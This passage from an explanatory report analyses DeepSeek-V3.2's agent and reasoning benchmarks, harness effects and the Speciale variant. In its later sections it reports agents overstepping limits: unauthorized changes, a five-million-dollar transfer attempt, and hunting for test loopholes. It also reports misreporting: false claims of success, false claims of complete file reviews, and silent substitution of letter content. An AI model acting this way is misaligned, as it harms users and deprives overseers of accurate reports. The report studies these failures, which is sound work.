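A higher limit on steps could also change which method does better. Xia and colleagues allowed only 100, and 38% of Qwen3.5's attempts with summaries ended without an answer, compared with 17% of those with discarding. Feng and colleagues found that discarding also came out ahead, by about three points, with two models other than DeepSeek's.

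DeepSeek's main finding that a plain reset is at least competitive with a summary on this kind of question is therefore fairly well supported, though its 7.4-point margin doesn't hold across models.

### Where discarding should fail

A model using discard-all can't solve a question that needs more evidence than fits below the trigger, because every new attempt has the same amount of room. Zhao and colleagues built harder questions, on which correct attempts averaged 61 tool calls, compared with 35 on BrowseComp. Discard-all raised V4-Flash's score on these questions from 10.0% to 12.4%. It recovered a net of less than 3% of the questions the model had failed, compared with 20% on BrowseComp.

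A reset can also come just after the model has found something useful. In an example from Feng and colleagues, V3.2 had spent 23 steps trying to identify a rapper, and its context held three wrong guesses and one promising new name. With discard-all, the model went back to a broad search. With summarization, the summary kept the wrong guess that had dominated the search. Only the version that kept the last five steps followed the new name to the answer.

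Work that accumulates in the conversation is probably most at risk. If a user asks for every museum in a region with its opening hours, an agent that has listed 60 museums only in its messages loses the list, but one that saved the list to a file can continue if it knows to look there.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that in long coding and research tasks, agents that summarized and restarted could recover their progress from files on disk but lost rules that existed only in the conversation. In one benchmark, where the agent has to rebuild a program from scratch, the instructions include three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one of them on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times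 as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

Discard-all keeps the original prompt word for word, including any rules in it, which makes it safer in one respect. But a user may add a rule later, such as "don't touch the billing code". BrowseComp has one user message per task, so DeepSeek's results don't show what would happen to a rule added partway through.

Summaries and discard-all also work poorly for searches that involve images. Su and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks of this kind, and both did worse than using no strategy. On one benchmark, discard-all lowered the score from 27.3% to 24.7%, while a method that kept the original images raised it to 31.7%.

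### Discarding in a model built to keep its reasoning

V3.2 keeps its reasoning traces between tool calls, but it got its best BrowseComp score with discard-all, which deletes those traces along with everything else once the context window is nearly full. The two choices are compatible because the model needs to remember its plan while following it, but by the time the window is nearly full, the plan has often failed.

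What remains in the context also matters. When MiniMax removed only M2's earlier thinking, the model did much worse on BrowseComp, probably because it still had a long list of searches but no record of why it had made them. Discard-all removes the searches too, so the model starts again from the question.

Asking V3.2 for a summary can conflict with its rule for retaining reasoning. OpenCode, the coding harness that Salle and colleagues used, requests the summary in a user message, so V3.2 would discard its reasoning traces and write the summary from only its tool calls and results.

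In a test by Salle and colleagues, removing reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 on a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers. It did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it sent its own summary request as a user message. If it did, this could be part of the reason summaries did poorly. A developer could avoid the problem by adding the request to the latest tool result.

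### Why the scores are not directly comparable

V3.2's BrowseComp score ranges from below GPT-5's 54.9 to well above it, depending on the strategy. DeepSeek's benchmark table marks scores that depend on such a strategy with an asterisk. V3.2's score of 67.6 measures the model together with a harness that lets it start again, and another model might gain as much from the same harness.

The strategies also use more computation. In Xia and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 made 22 tool calls per BrowseComp question without a strategy, 41 with discarding and 58 with summaries. Feng and colleagues found that the strategies helped little when the model could take only a few steps, and that some did worse than no strategy. DeepSeek's researchers say that comparisons should count the computation actually used.

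Xia and colleagues compared parallel attempts with overflow strategies, giving each the same number of tool calls. The best overflow strategy beat parallel attempts on BrowseComp. On xbench-DeepSearch, another web search benchmark, where the models gave up less often, parallel attempts without any overflow strategy did as well or better.

Even without a strategy, the same model can score differently in different tests. V3.2 scored 51.4 in DeepSeek's test and 43.5 in Feng and colleagues', which used a sample of the questions and different search tools. *GLM-5* (2026) also reports that BrowseComp scores depend on which language model marks the answers and on the instructions that model is given.

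### Later use of these strategies

DeepSeek still used discard-all with V4 on BrowseComp, despite the model's larger context window. V4 can read one million tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports a limit of 512K tokens and 500 steps for this test. That gave V4 four times as much room as V3.2 had before it had to start again.

Other developers intervene much earlier. For its search benchmarks, MiniMax drops all the model's replies and tool results at 30% of the maximum context, or about 58,000 tokens with a 192K window (*The MiniMax-M2 Series*). The GLM-5 researchers reset at 32,000 tokens because they saw accuracy fall substantially in very long contexts, such as those over 100,000. If V3.2 has the same weakness, its trigger at 102,000 tokens is rather late.

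Some newer methods try to keep the benefit of a fresh start without losing all the earlier work. GLM-5 keeps only the most recent steps and does a full reset if the context still grows too long. This combination beat discard-all alone at every budget tested and reached 75.9 on BrowseComp. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Xiaomi's model summarizes its work and saves the full history to a file it can consult later.

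Feng and colleagues let the model choose how to cut its context. Each time the context needs to be cut, their system tries summarizing it, clearing it and keeping only the last few steps. It continues each version for a few more steps, then has the model pick the most promising one. This raised V3.2's score on their BrowseComp sample to 62.5, from 58.0 with discard-all.

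## How DeepSeek-V3.2 scored as an agent and how far to trust the scores

DeepSeek compared V3.2 with five other models on ten agent tests, including BrowseComp. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, as reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. An asterisk marks a score that depends on an overflow strategy.

| Test | Task | V3.2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | MiniMax M2 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
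|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 46.4 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 42.8 | 54.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in Python projects | 73.1 | 71.3 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 76.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in other programming languages | 70.2 | 61.1 | 56.5 | 55.3 | 68.0 | – |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 51.4 / 67.6* | 60.2* | 44.0 | 54.9 | 24.1 | – |
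| BrowseComp-ZH | The same in Chinese | 65.0 | 62.3 | 48.5 | 63.0 | 42.4 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions, with search | 40.8 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 32.0 | 45.8 |
| τ²-bench | Serving a simulated customer | 80.3 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| MCP-Universe | Working in existing services through MCP | 45.9 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 47.9 | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| MCP-Mark | The same, with long tasks in GitHub and a browser | 38.0 | 20.4 | 24.4 | 50.9 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
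| Tool-Decathlon | Long tasks with many different tools | 35.2 | 17.6 | 16.0 | 29.0 | 38.6 | 36.4 |

The comparison included just two open models because DeepSeek left out those that couldn't reason while using tools. V3.2 beat both on every test except Humanity's Last Exam, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 4.1 points higher. V3.2's lead was largest on tests with the most varied tools. It scored twice as high as Kimi on Tool-Decathlon, but only 1.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.

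On seven of the ten tests, the best closed model beat V3.2 by 3.4 to 12.9 points. All three closed models did better than V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Universe. But V3.2 beat GPT-5 by 11.2 points on Terminal Bench, and it had the highest reported scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and BrowseComp-ZH, though DeepSeek gives no Gemini score for either.

DeepSeek's own figures support its claim to have narrowed the gap between open and closed models. On Tool-Decathlon, the best closed model led Kimi, another open model, by 21 points and V3.2 by 3.4. The comparison somewhat favors V3.2 because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.5, whose system card the researchers cite.

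### With and without thinking

DeepSeek also ran seven of the tests in non-thinking mode:

| Test | Non-thinking | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.1 | 73.1 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.9 | 70.2 | +1.3 |
| τ²-bench | 77.2 | 80.3 | +3.1 |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6 | 45.9 | +7.3 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 37.1 | 46.4 | +9.3 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 25.6 | 35.2 | +9.6 |
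| MCP-Mark | 26.5 | 38.0 | +11.5 |

V3.2 scored higher with thinking on all seven tests, but the gain on SWE-bench Verified was five tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The gains on the last four tests are much larger. On MCP-Mark, V3.2 completed 43% more tasks when it could think. DeepSeek gives no margins of error for any of these scores.

V3.2 without thinking scored higher on all seven tests than either open rival did with thinking. The margin was only 0.3 points on τ²-bench but 8 points on Tool-Decathlon. Reasoning during tool use therefore can't explain all of V3.2's lead over these models. Its training tasks may explain much of it, though the models differ in many other ways too.

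The comparison between thinking and non-thinking modes does not test V3.2's rule for keeping its reasoning. DeepSeek would have needed a run in which the model wrote a reasoning trace before each tool call and lost it before the next. Fresh reasoning at each step may account for most of the gain, as it did in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment. The two modes also differ in their training, since DeepSeek used different models to write the examples for each. A model in non-thinking mode can still write short notes in its ordinary text, so the lower scores don't come from an agent with no reasoning.

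Software repair can benefit from more thinking. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that going from no thinking to maximum effort raised V4-Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified by 7.0 points, from 73.6 to 80.6, and its score on Tool-Decathlon by only 5.5.

### How the harness changes a score

V3.2 has three scores on Terminal Bench 2.0, depending on the mode and the harness:

| Mode | Claude Code | Terminus |
|---|---|---|
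| Thinking | 46.4 | Not tested |
| Non-thinking | 37.1 | 39.3 |

DeepSeek did not test thinking mode with Terminus, which would clear the model's reasoning at every step. In non-thinking mode, where this doesn't matter, the model scored 2.2 points higher with Terminus than with the other harness. The 7.1-point gap between thinking mode with the other harness (46.4) and non-thinking mode with Terminus (39.3) therefore combines a gain from thinking with a small loss from changing the harness.

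The choice of harness affects V3.2's rank. With a score of 39.3, it would fall below Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stay ahead of GPT-5 and both open models. DeepSeek doesn't say which harness produced the other models' scores, so it is unclear how much of V3.2's lead comes from the model.

DeepSeek later measured this effect more thoroughly by running one model in eight harness configurations with the same tasks and settings (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). On Terminal Bench 2.1, a revised version of the test, the score ranged from 84.1 in OpenAI's Codex to 90.6 in the minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness. On DeepSWE, another software test, it ranged from 65.5 in OpenCode to 74.2 in mini-SWE.

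The two simplest configurations, which give the model only a command line, scored highest on both tests. DeepSeek's standard configuration, with 26 tools, scored 4.8 points lower on Terminal Bench than its minimal mode. The software version mattered far less, as four releases of Claude Code scored within 1.4 points of one another.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. In DeepSeek's main comparison, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 on DeepSWE and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0. V4.1-Flash would have trailed Claude Opus 5 in any of the other seven configurations. DeepSeek had a good reason to use mini-SWE, since it is the test's official setup, but a developer with a different harness can learn very little from such a narrow lead.

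### The conditions of DeepSeek's tests

DeepSeek ran all the models on MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark in its own environments. Every model had the same tools, which makes the comparison within the table fairer. But DeepSeek says its search and browser tools might differ slightly from the official ones, so readers shouldn't compare these scores with those on public leaderboards.

τ²-bench needs a language model to play the customer, and DeepSeek gave V3.2 that role as well. The customer can affect the result. If it forgets to mention that it wants a refund to a particular card, the agent may fail through no fault of its own. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to carry out some of the steps. DeepSeek doesn't say which model played the customer for the other five, so V3.2's 0.1-point lead over GPT-5 means nothing, and even a gap of a few points is doubtful.

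V3.2 scored 63.8 on τ²-bench's airline tasks, 81.1 on retail and 96.2 on telecom. DeepSeek weighted the three categories equally to get an average of 80.3, although the airline category is much smaller. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) collected 9,876 τ²-bench runs from other models, and only 18% of them were on airline tasks. With those proportions, V3.2's average would be about 84. Equal weighting is reasonable, but the resulting score can't be compared with an average over all tasks.

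The benchmark counts a run as a success if the database ends in the right state, whatever the agent did on the way. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found that the agent broke a procedure in 27% to 78% of successful runs on the original τ-bench, for instance by skipping a required policy check.

DeepSeek's researchers also say that V3.2 was not trained on the tool-use benchmarks' environments and tools during reinforcement learning, so its scores there show that it can generalize. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the training tasks are private. The claim also doesn't cover pre-training or the examples from the specialist models. Still, it is plausible for services such as Notion, and the separate experiment that used only synthetic tasks supports it.

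The claim does not extend to the coding and search tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of GitHub issues with tests that the fix must pass, and DeepSeek's 24,667 code tasks have the same form. BrowseComp questions closely resemble DeepSeek's 50,275 search tasks. High scores on these tests show that V3.2 is good at kinds of work it was trained on heavily. The researchers don't mention removing SWE-bench issues from the millions they collected, so some overlap is possible. Tool-Decathlon and the two MCP tests are better evidence of how V3.2 handles something new.

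Agents can also cheat on tests. When DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash on coding, it restricted internet access, deleted the projects' commit histories and cleared stored software packages that might contain answers. The model still looked for loopholes, and in one security test it took apart core Ubuntu packages to find vulnerabilities. The V3.2 report doesn't describe precautions like these.

### Why SWE-bench Verified has lost value

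In December 2025, the scores of the six models in DeepSeek's table spanned 7.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. By April 2026, the leading models had almost the same score. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 80.2 for Kimi K2.6, 80.6 for V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 80.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of three tasks between the best and the worst. But the same four models were 305 rating points apart on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

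OpenAI found in its 2026 audit that many of the tests its engineers examined reject correct fixes and that models had seen some of the problems in training. Both findings are reasons to distrust the remaining differences. DeepSeek left the benchmark out of its agent results for V4.1-Flash and wrote that standard benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

V3.2's score of 73.1 shows that the model could fix many real bugs. The score is only weak evidence that V3.2 was better than Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 71.3, or worse than GPT-5, which scored 74.9.

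### Unrequested actions

Outside researchers have tested whether V3.2 stays within its instructions, which DeepSeek's benchmarks hardly measure. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. A program, rather than a language model, then compared this list with the changes the agent made.

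A typical request is to answer a customer's email about an outage. The agent replies but also comments on a linked internal ticket, which nobody asked for. In 45 of the tasks the request is ambiguous. The user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two with that subject. The instructions tell the agent to ask in such cases, so any change it makes before asking counts as a violation.

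| Model | Goal met | Unauthorized change | Acted on an ambiguous request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

V3.2 met the goal about as often as GPT-5.4 but made unauthorized changes three times as often. Of the 11 models in the study, it was the most likely to act on an ambiguous request, which it did in 28 of 45 cases. Those 28 make up more than half of its 48 runs with unauthorized changes. The other 20 runs came from 156 clear requests, a rate of 13%, compared with an average of 8.4% for all the models.

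Every model's goal rate is inflated because ambiguous tasks have no defined goal and automatically count as met. On the unambiguous tasks alone, V3.2 met the goal in about 84% of runs.

Each model had only one run per task, and most of the other models are newer than V3.2. People can also disagree about what a request allows, since some users would welcome the comment on the ticket. But the gap between V3.2 and GPT-5.4 is 16.4 points, with a 95% interval of 8.9 to 24.8, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

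### Knowing when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognize when they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent scores on a pair only if it completes the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

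V3.2 scored 41.4%, which put it twelfth of 17 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. V3.2's results varied greatly with the type of problem:

| Problem | V3.2 | V4-Pro | Best of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a tool it needs | 75.4% | 55.6% | 96.7% |
| The request leaves out a detail | 51.7% | 51.6% | 69.4% |
| The request is ambiguous | 43.3% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| The action has high stakes | 29.4% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
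| A tool fails during the task | 25.1% | 41.1% | 76.1% |

V3.2 usually responded well when it could see from the start that a tool was missing, but it did worse than any other model when a tool failed partway through. It mostly failed by not holding back when it should have. Among the pairs where V3.2 completed the task with working tools, it correctly held back in only 31% of the tasks with a failed tool.

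This fits the concern that DeepSeek's general tasks always have a solution and so may not teach a model when to give up. But the test can't show that training caused V3.2's behaviour, and V3.2 did well when tools were missing, which suggests that it hadn't learned to act every time.

V3.2 scored above average on ambiguous requests here, although it came last on them in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. This may be because the agent can detect the ambiguity in Liu and colleagues' tasks from the request or the list of tools, while in the office tasks it has to notice two matching emails in the data. The samples are also small, with 30 to 39 pairs for each type of problem.

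V4-Pro scored 36.9% overall, lower than V3.2. It was better at completing the sound tasks but held back less often on the others. In one run it tried to transfer five million dollars, and the payment failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B also attempted the transfer.

How often V3.2 avoids unsafe tool calls also depends on the wording of its instructions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that 21% of V3.2's interactions contained no unsafe call under neutral instructions, compared with 50% under instructions that encouraged tool use. V3.2 was the only model in the study whose share rose. It rose because V3.2 used fewer tools when encouraged to use them, and an agent that calls no tools can't make an unsafe call. Excluding this effect, the difference shrank to 14% versus 22%.

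### False reports of success

τ²-bench gives a failed run the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, although a false claim does much more harm. Advani found that the agent had claimed success in 45% of the failed airline runs in his collection and 47% of the failed retail runs. The rate was only 3% in telecom, where the customer can check the result. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 79%.

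The collection contains no DeepSeek model. V3.2 failed 36% of its airline tasks. If those failures ended with a false claim as often as the average model's did, about 16% of all its airline conversations would have ended with one, but its actual rate could be very different.

Two tests from September and October 2026 cover DeepSeek-V3.2's successors. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and report what they had covered. The files fit in every model's context window. A file counted as covered if the agent had read at least one line unique to it.

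V4-Flash, running in Claude Code, covered every file in 33 of 100 runs. In the other 67, it admitted missing files in 10, didn't mention it in 15 and falsely claimed a complete review in 42. The average rate of false claims across all 12 models was 36%, so V4-Flash was not unusual. Agents that made false claims missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

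*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure during everyday tasks, for example with a message from a supposed authority or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. It classified V4.1-Flash as misleading in 10 of 466 runs, or 2%, compared with 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Opus 5. In one of the misleading runs, V4.1-Flash had to send a resignation letter, but the file was empty. It wrote new content, attached it, and didn't tell the user about the substitution.

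These results don't show that DeepSeek fixed the problem between V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash, because the two studies test different behaviors. A long file review gives an agent an incentive to skip work and then claim to have done it, while Zhang and colleagues' tasks mostly test how an agent reports obstacles.

### Scores of later models

V4 overtook V3.2 by a wide margin within five months:

| Test | V3.2, thinking | V4-Flash, non-thinking | V4-Flash, maximum effort | V4-Pro, maximum effort |
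|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 46.4 | 49.1 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 70.2 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| Tool-Decathlon | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| BrowseComp, with discard-all | 67.6 | – | 73.2 | 83.4 |

V4-Flash has less than half as many parameters as V3.2, yet its non-thinking mode beat V3.2's thinking mode on Terminal Bench and Tool-Decathlon. Some of V4's gain on the coding and search tests may come from the setup, since DeepSeek ran those tests in its own harness and gave V4 a longer context.

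V4.1-Flash's score of 90.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1 can't be set beside V3.2's 46.4, because the test has changed. DeepSeek reports 67.9 for V4-Pro on version 2.0 and 87.9 on version 2.1, and the second figure may also belong to a later release of the model. Newer versions of the benchmark are much harder and separate the models better:

| Terminal Bench version | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
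|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 87.9 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| 3.0 | 11.8 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 43.3 |
| 4.0 | 12.4 | 31.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |

V4-Pro trails Claude Opus 5 by 1.2 points on version 2.1 and by 39.4 points on version 4.0. V4.1-Flash closes about half of the version 4.0 gap, and its researchers attribute the rest to tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. They also write that the model comes close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in everyday use, but their results table includes neither. They concede that it does not match the leading closed models on the hardest problems.

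## The Speciale variant

DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to find out what V3.2 could do if it reasoned for longer. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the researchers trained the model only on reasoning data, without the agent tasks or the training on human preferences. They also reduced the length penalty during reinforcement learning and added the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's November 2025 model for writing mathematical proofs.

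A smaller length penalty changes which habits increase the model's reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an answer again takes 10,000 tokens and raises the model's chance of being right from 80% to 85%, which adds 0.05 to its reward on average. A penalty of 0.1 for those tokens outweighs the gain, so the model learns to skip the check, but with a penalty of 0.02 it learns to check.

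DeepSeek calls Speciale its "high-compute" variant. This describes its long outputs, since DeepSeek gives no separate training budget for it.

DeepSeek served Speciale at a temporary address from 1 December 2025 until 15:59 UTC on 15 December, at the same price per token as V3.2. In its announcement, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company said that the temporary service was for community evaluation and research, and that Speciale did not support tool calls. Without tool calls, each turn has only one reasoning trace, so V3.2's rule for keeping traces never applies. Speciale therefore tests long reasoning but provides no evidence about reasoning during tool use.

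### Rewarding proofs as well as answers

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards a correct final answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that many problems ask for a proof, so they have no final answer to check. Models trained this way also often accept proofs with obvious flaws.

The researchers therefore trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a proof, lists the faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 problems from the contest section of the website Art of Problem Solving, had a version of V3.2-Exp write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier's reward is

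$$1-|s'-s|.$$

A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if the fault it cites isn't there. To prevent this, the researchers had experts grade some of the verifier's reviews, then trained another model to grade reviews the same way, which they call meta-verification. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's grade. The average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. These grades came from the same kind of model that supplied the reward, so they are weaker evidence than expert grades would be.

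The verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. When the researchers asked this model to write a proof and review it in one response, it tended to call its work correct even if the verifier easily found faults. They responded by rewarding the proof and the model's own review of it together:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

The proof's reward is the verifier's score. The review's reward depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification grade. If that grade is 1, the total works out as follows:

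| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof has failed, the model gets a reward of 0.24 if its answer acknowledges the failure and nothing if it claims success. Repairing the proof gets a much higher reward, which gives the model a strong incentive to check for faults before it answers. V3.2's reward for agent tasks, as DeepSeek describes it, has no such component, so an agent that reports failure gets no more than one that claims success.

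As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them, so the researchers automated the scoring of new proofs. The verifier reviews each proof many times, and a majority vote over several rounds of meta-verification decides whether each reported fault is real. If enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, it gets a score of 1. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and the researchers say its scores agreed well with experts' judgements.

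Repeated reviews can catch errors that a single review would miss. If a review finds a given error 10% of the time, 64 independent reviews have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.9⁶⁴) of finding it at least once. But reviews from one model aren't fully independent, and adding more won't help with an error that the model never detects.

### Accuracy and output length

DeepSeek compared Speciale with standard V3.2 and two closed models, without tools. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or the rating for Codeforces, with the average output in thousands of tokens in brackets:

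| Test | Type | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | V3.2 | Speciale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics contest | 94.6 (13) | 95.0 (15) | 93.1 (16) | 96.0 (23) |
| HMMT February 2025 | Mathematics contest | 88.3 (16) | 97.5 (16) | 92.5 (19) | 99.2 (27) |
| HMMT November 2025 | Mathematics contest | 89.2 (20) | 93.3 (15) | 90.2 (18) | 94.4 (25) |
| IMOAnswerBench | Olympiad problems with short answers | 76.0 (31) | 83.3 (18) | 78.3 (27) | 84.5 (45) |
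| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 84.5 (13) | 90.7 (13) | 83.3 (16) | 88.7 (27) |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2537 (29) | 2708 (22) | 2386 (42) | 2701 (77) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.7 (8) | 91.9 (8) | 82.4 (7) | 85.7 (16) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 26.3 (15) | 37.7 (15) | 25.1 (21) | 30.6 (35) |

Standard V3.2 beats GPT-5 on three of the mathematics tests and trails it on the other five tests. Its largest deficit is on Codeforces, where it is 151 rating points behind.

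Speciale beats Gemini on the four mathematics tests, by only 1.0 to 1.7 points, and trails it on the other four. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a one-point lead there amounts to 0.3 problems per run, which is too little to rank the models. Gemini's leads are clearer on the two tests that depend most on knowledge, at 6.2 and 7.1 points. DeepSeek's researchers say V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it had less pre-training, and longer reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned.

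Speciale's largest gain over standard V3.2 is on Codeforces, where its rating is 315 points higher. Under the usual Elo formula, it would finish ahead of V3.2 about 86% of the time. But it uses 77,000 tokens per problem to reach a rating of 2701, while Gemini reaches 2708 with 22,000. Across the eight tests, Speciale generates 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens as Gemini and 1.4 to 2.3 times as many as V3.2.

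DeepSeek acknowledges that Speciale uses tokens much less efficiently than Gemini. It says it trained standard V3.2 under stricter token limits to reduce cost and response time.

DeepSeek attributes Speciale's higher scores to its additional reasoning, but it also changed the training data and the proof rewards. A model that differed from V3.2 only in the length penalty would have been a cleaner test. Long output isn't enough on its own. Kimi K2 Thinking used more tokens than Speciale on both HMMT contests (31,000 and 29,000) but scored lower (89.4 and 89.2).

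### Contest results

DeepSeek also tested Speciale on the problems from four 2025 contests, allowing up to 128K tokens per output and no tools or internet access.

| Contest | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 35 of 42 points | Write, check and revise |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), in English | 102 of 126 points | Write, check and revise |
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) | 492 of 600 points | 500 candidates per problem, up to 50 submitted |
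| ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest | 10 of 12 problems | 32 candidates per problem |

At the IMO, Speciale got full marks on five problems and no points on the sixth. Its CMO proofs were less complete, earning full marks on only one problem, 18 of 21 points on four others and 9 on the last.

For both olympiads, the model wrote a proof, evaluated it and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect score or reached a limit on revisions. DeepSeek's researchers call this process identical to the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes two processes. In the first, the model revises a single proof over at most eight attempts, and several of these chains can run in parallel. The second is a much larger search that begins with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. In each round, the model pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight reviews and writes one revised proof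 per pair, for a total of 512. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds, by which point the model could have written more than 8,000 proofs for one problem.

DeepSeekMath-V2 used the larger search to solve five of the six IMO problems, the same number as Speciale. The description of Speciale's test fits the smaller procedure better, because the model stops when it gives itself a perfect score. But DeepSeek doesn't publish the limit on revisions or the number of parallel attempts, so the amount of computation Speciale used to score 35 points is unknown.

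The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem and counts the best result on each part. Speciale wrote 500 programs for each problem. DeepSeek removed those that failed the sample tests or were too long, and used V3.2-Exp to remove those in which Speciale had refused or said it couldn't solve the problem. DeepSeek then submitted the 50 remaining programs with the longest reasoning traces. It doesn't explain why it chose by length. Perhaps a short trace on a hard problem often means that the model settled for a partial solution.

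Human contestants also get 50 submissions, but they can't write 500 programs for each problem and choose among them. Speciale averaged 77,000 tokens on Codeforces problems. If each program took that many, the programs for all six problems would have required 231 million tokens.

For the ICPC problems, DeepSeek applied the same filters to 32 programs per problem. Speciale needed 14 submissions to solve ten problems, and it solved seven of them on the first try.

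"Gold-medal level" means that these scores would have earned a gold medal. DeepSeek ran the tests itself and ranked Speciale against the actual contestants, placing it tenth at the IOI and second at the ICPC finals. DeepSeek says it kept to the contests' limits on time and attempts. It doesn't say who graded the proofs, or how it kept the 2025 problems, which were public before Speciale's release, out of the training data. The scores also came from many attempts or repeated revisions, whereas a user who sends one request gets one attempt.

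Some contest organisers have allowed a stricter test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that official juries graded AI solutions submitted to two university contests in late 2025, the Miklós Schweitzer and the Putnam. According to the paper, the Miklós Schweitzer jury did not know that a language model had written the solutions.

Speciale is general in the sense that it can reason about many subjects, as its science scores show. DeepSeek's researchers call it "general-purpose" and say it reached gold level at the IOI and ICPC without targeted training, which is reasonable if they mean that they did not prepare it for those two contests in particular. But its reinforcement learning used only reasoning data, and mathematics and programming are two of the main reasoning domains in DeepSeek's training. Speciale also did not get the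 agent and preference training that makes standard V3.2 a general assistant.

### Independent tests

The testing firm Artificial Analysis got similar accuracy on most of the tests it shares with DeepSeek. The website Design for Online lists the firm's results on its page *DeepSeek: DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale*:

| Test | DeepSeek | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 85.7 | 87.1 |
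| LiveCodeBench | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6 | 26.1 |

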